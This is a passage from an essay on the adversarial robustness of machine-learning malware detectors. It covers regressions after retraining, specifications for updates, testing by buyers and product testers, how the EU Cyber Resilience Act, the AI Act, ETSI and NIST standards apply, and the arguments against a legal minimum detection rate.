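Training for robustness can cause regressions. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* reports that, at a false alarm rate of 1%, a model retrained on manipulated files missed 169 malicious files that the earlier model had caught and flagged 154 harmless files that the earlier model had cleared. On files from 2022 to 2024, the retrained model missed 1,640 malicious files that the earlier one had caught. A company that measured only the improvement against manipulated files would not have seen these regressions.

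Robustness can also regress when a model is updated. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that even when an update makes an image classifier more robust overall, some altered images that did not fool the old version can fool the new one. The training method it proposes reduced the problem but was tested only on images.

Signatures can prevent some regressions because they keep matching known files however the model changes, but they help less with new altered versions of those files.

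The email scanner's specification therefore needs a rule for updates, for example that each update may lose at most 0.1% of earlier detections of both original and manipulated malware. To check this, the company would keep an archive of files that it never uses for training and test each new version on it. By the calculation above, testing about 3,000 independent files with no lost detections would be enough to show that the loss rate is below 0.1%.

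### Buyers and product testers

A large buyer could put such a specification into a contract now. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, explicitly allows any public or private organisation to set stricter conditions for the products it buys, although member states generally cannot add their own conditions for selling a product on matters the Act covers. Governments can also require more of the technology that essential organisations use. A contract suits the specification well because the buyer knows how many false alarms its staff can handle.

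Most buyers can't run these tests themselves and rely on public comparisons, such as the antivirus ratings that AV-TEST, a German laboratory, publishes regularly. In their study of layered detectors, Ponte and colleagues observe that such comparisons report detection rates and false alarms on fixed sets of files, but not robustness to manipulated files. Testers could add a curve of detection rate against change budget without waiting for a new law. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, would be a natural place to agree on the method because it sets standards for how testers work.

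### European law

The Cyber Resilience Act covers antivirus software. Springlex's *Annex III Important Products with Digital Elements* (2024) reproduces the Act's list of "important" products, in which class I includes software that searches for, removes or quarantines malicious software. The category is defined by function, so it covers learned detectors as well as signature scanners. As adopted, most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

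Manufacturers of important products have to show that they comply with the Act. According to Bauer Group's *Product Lists (Annex III & IV)*, a company's guide to the Act, a class I product needs an EU type examination, a check by an outside body, if it has no harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is one the EU has accepted as a way to show compliance. A standard for anti-malware products could therefore make a robustness test a normal part of bringing them to the European market.

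The Act itself sets no detection rate. It describes its requirements as "objective-oriented and technology-neutral", and one of them is that manufacturers release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is debatable whether weakness against manipulated files counts as a vulnerability. A missed file could be considered poor performance, since the attacker has not broken into the antivirus product. But the CERT Coordination Center published the 2019 Cylance weakness as a vulnerability, and that weakness fits the ordinary meaning of the word.

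If evading a detector counts as exploiting a vulnerability, a rule against known vulnerabilities needs a threshold. Every detector misses some malware, and its maker usually knows of examples, so without a threshold the rule would ban nearly all detectors. A specification could treat a single file that gets through as an ordinary miss and an easy change that gets most malware through as a vulnerability.

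According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, assessments of high-risk AI systems must consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including by adversarial attack. A high-risk system that meets the Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure.

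Those rules probably do not apply to an ordinary malware detector. The closest high-risk category in the AI Act is safety components of critical infrastructure, and under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The rules might apply to a detector built into some other high-risk system, but they would not apply to the email scanner. The Cyber Resilience Act is therefore the more relevant law for most antivirus products.

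### General standards for AI security

The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on 8 December 2025 and announced it the following month (ETSI, 2026). It contains 13 principles. The second is to design an AI system for security as well as functionality and performance, which is close to what Kolosnjaji and colleagues asked for. The ninth is to carry out appropriate testing and evaluation. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. The standard includes systems with deep neural networks, so it should cover commercial uses of MalConv and similar detectors, though not models built purely for research. But it is a baseline for AI in general, and a malware detector needs numerical requirements that would not apply to a chatbot.

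NIST's taxonomy is even less binding, since NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. Here it mainly helps by giving buyers and suppliers a shared vocabulary. NIST published a draft of a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems (AI that takes actions as well as answering questions) and should inform later standards. Because of that focus, the draft is unlikely to provide test levels for malware detectors.

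### The case against a mandate

Testing against a legal minimum would be expensive. Suppose a tester takes 5,000 malicious files and tries 1,000 versions of each, as the email scanner's specification allows. At four seconds per scan, about the average for the slowest layered system that Ponte and colleagues tested, the five million scans would take one computer 231 days. A hundred computers could finish in under three days, which is practical once or twice a year but not for daily updates. Small suppliers would find the testing hardest to afford. A sensible rule would require the full test only for major versions and a much smaller one, like the archive check, for routine updates.

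A minimum detection rate also encourages suppliers to flag more files. If the email scanner could reach 90% only by letting its false alarm rate rise from 0.1% to 1%, the large customer would have 500 harmless messages held each day instead of 50. Staff who see that many false alarms may start releasing messages without checking them. NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. That is a fair warning about hardening a given model, but it is less clear that the trade-off holds between different designs, since the boosted trees in EXE-Bench were among the best on both. Any mandate would still need a limit on false alarms as strict as its detection requirement.

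Another objection is that the threat may not justify the expense. NIST lists several cases in which researchers evaded commercial security models, including Cylance's, and states that these did not lead to attacks in the wild. The absence of recorded attacks is weak evidence that they are rare, but it is a reason to begin with changes that take little effort, such as added content. A fixed legal list could also make matters worse if suppliers concentrated on the listed changes and neglected new ones. The tester's secret changes would help prevent this only if the tester kept replacing them.

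Tests could also help attackers. A public collection of working manipulated files would save them effort, and a detailed ranking would show them which product to target and with what kind of change. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the files private, publishing results only for broad classes of change, and giving suppliers time to fix serious weaknesses first. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly limits disclosure. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, but not those found through good-faith testing, so the reporting duty gives suppliers no reason to avoid testing.

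These objections are stronger against a legal minimum than against a duty to test and disclose. Since no published design clearly meets even the email scanner's specification, a regulator who chose a minimum today would probably set it too low to matter or too high for anyone to reach. Requiring suppliers to give buyers a curve measured by an independent tester would cost less than a minimum that forced them to redesign their products. It would also produce the data a regulator would need to set a minimum later.
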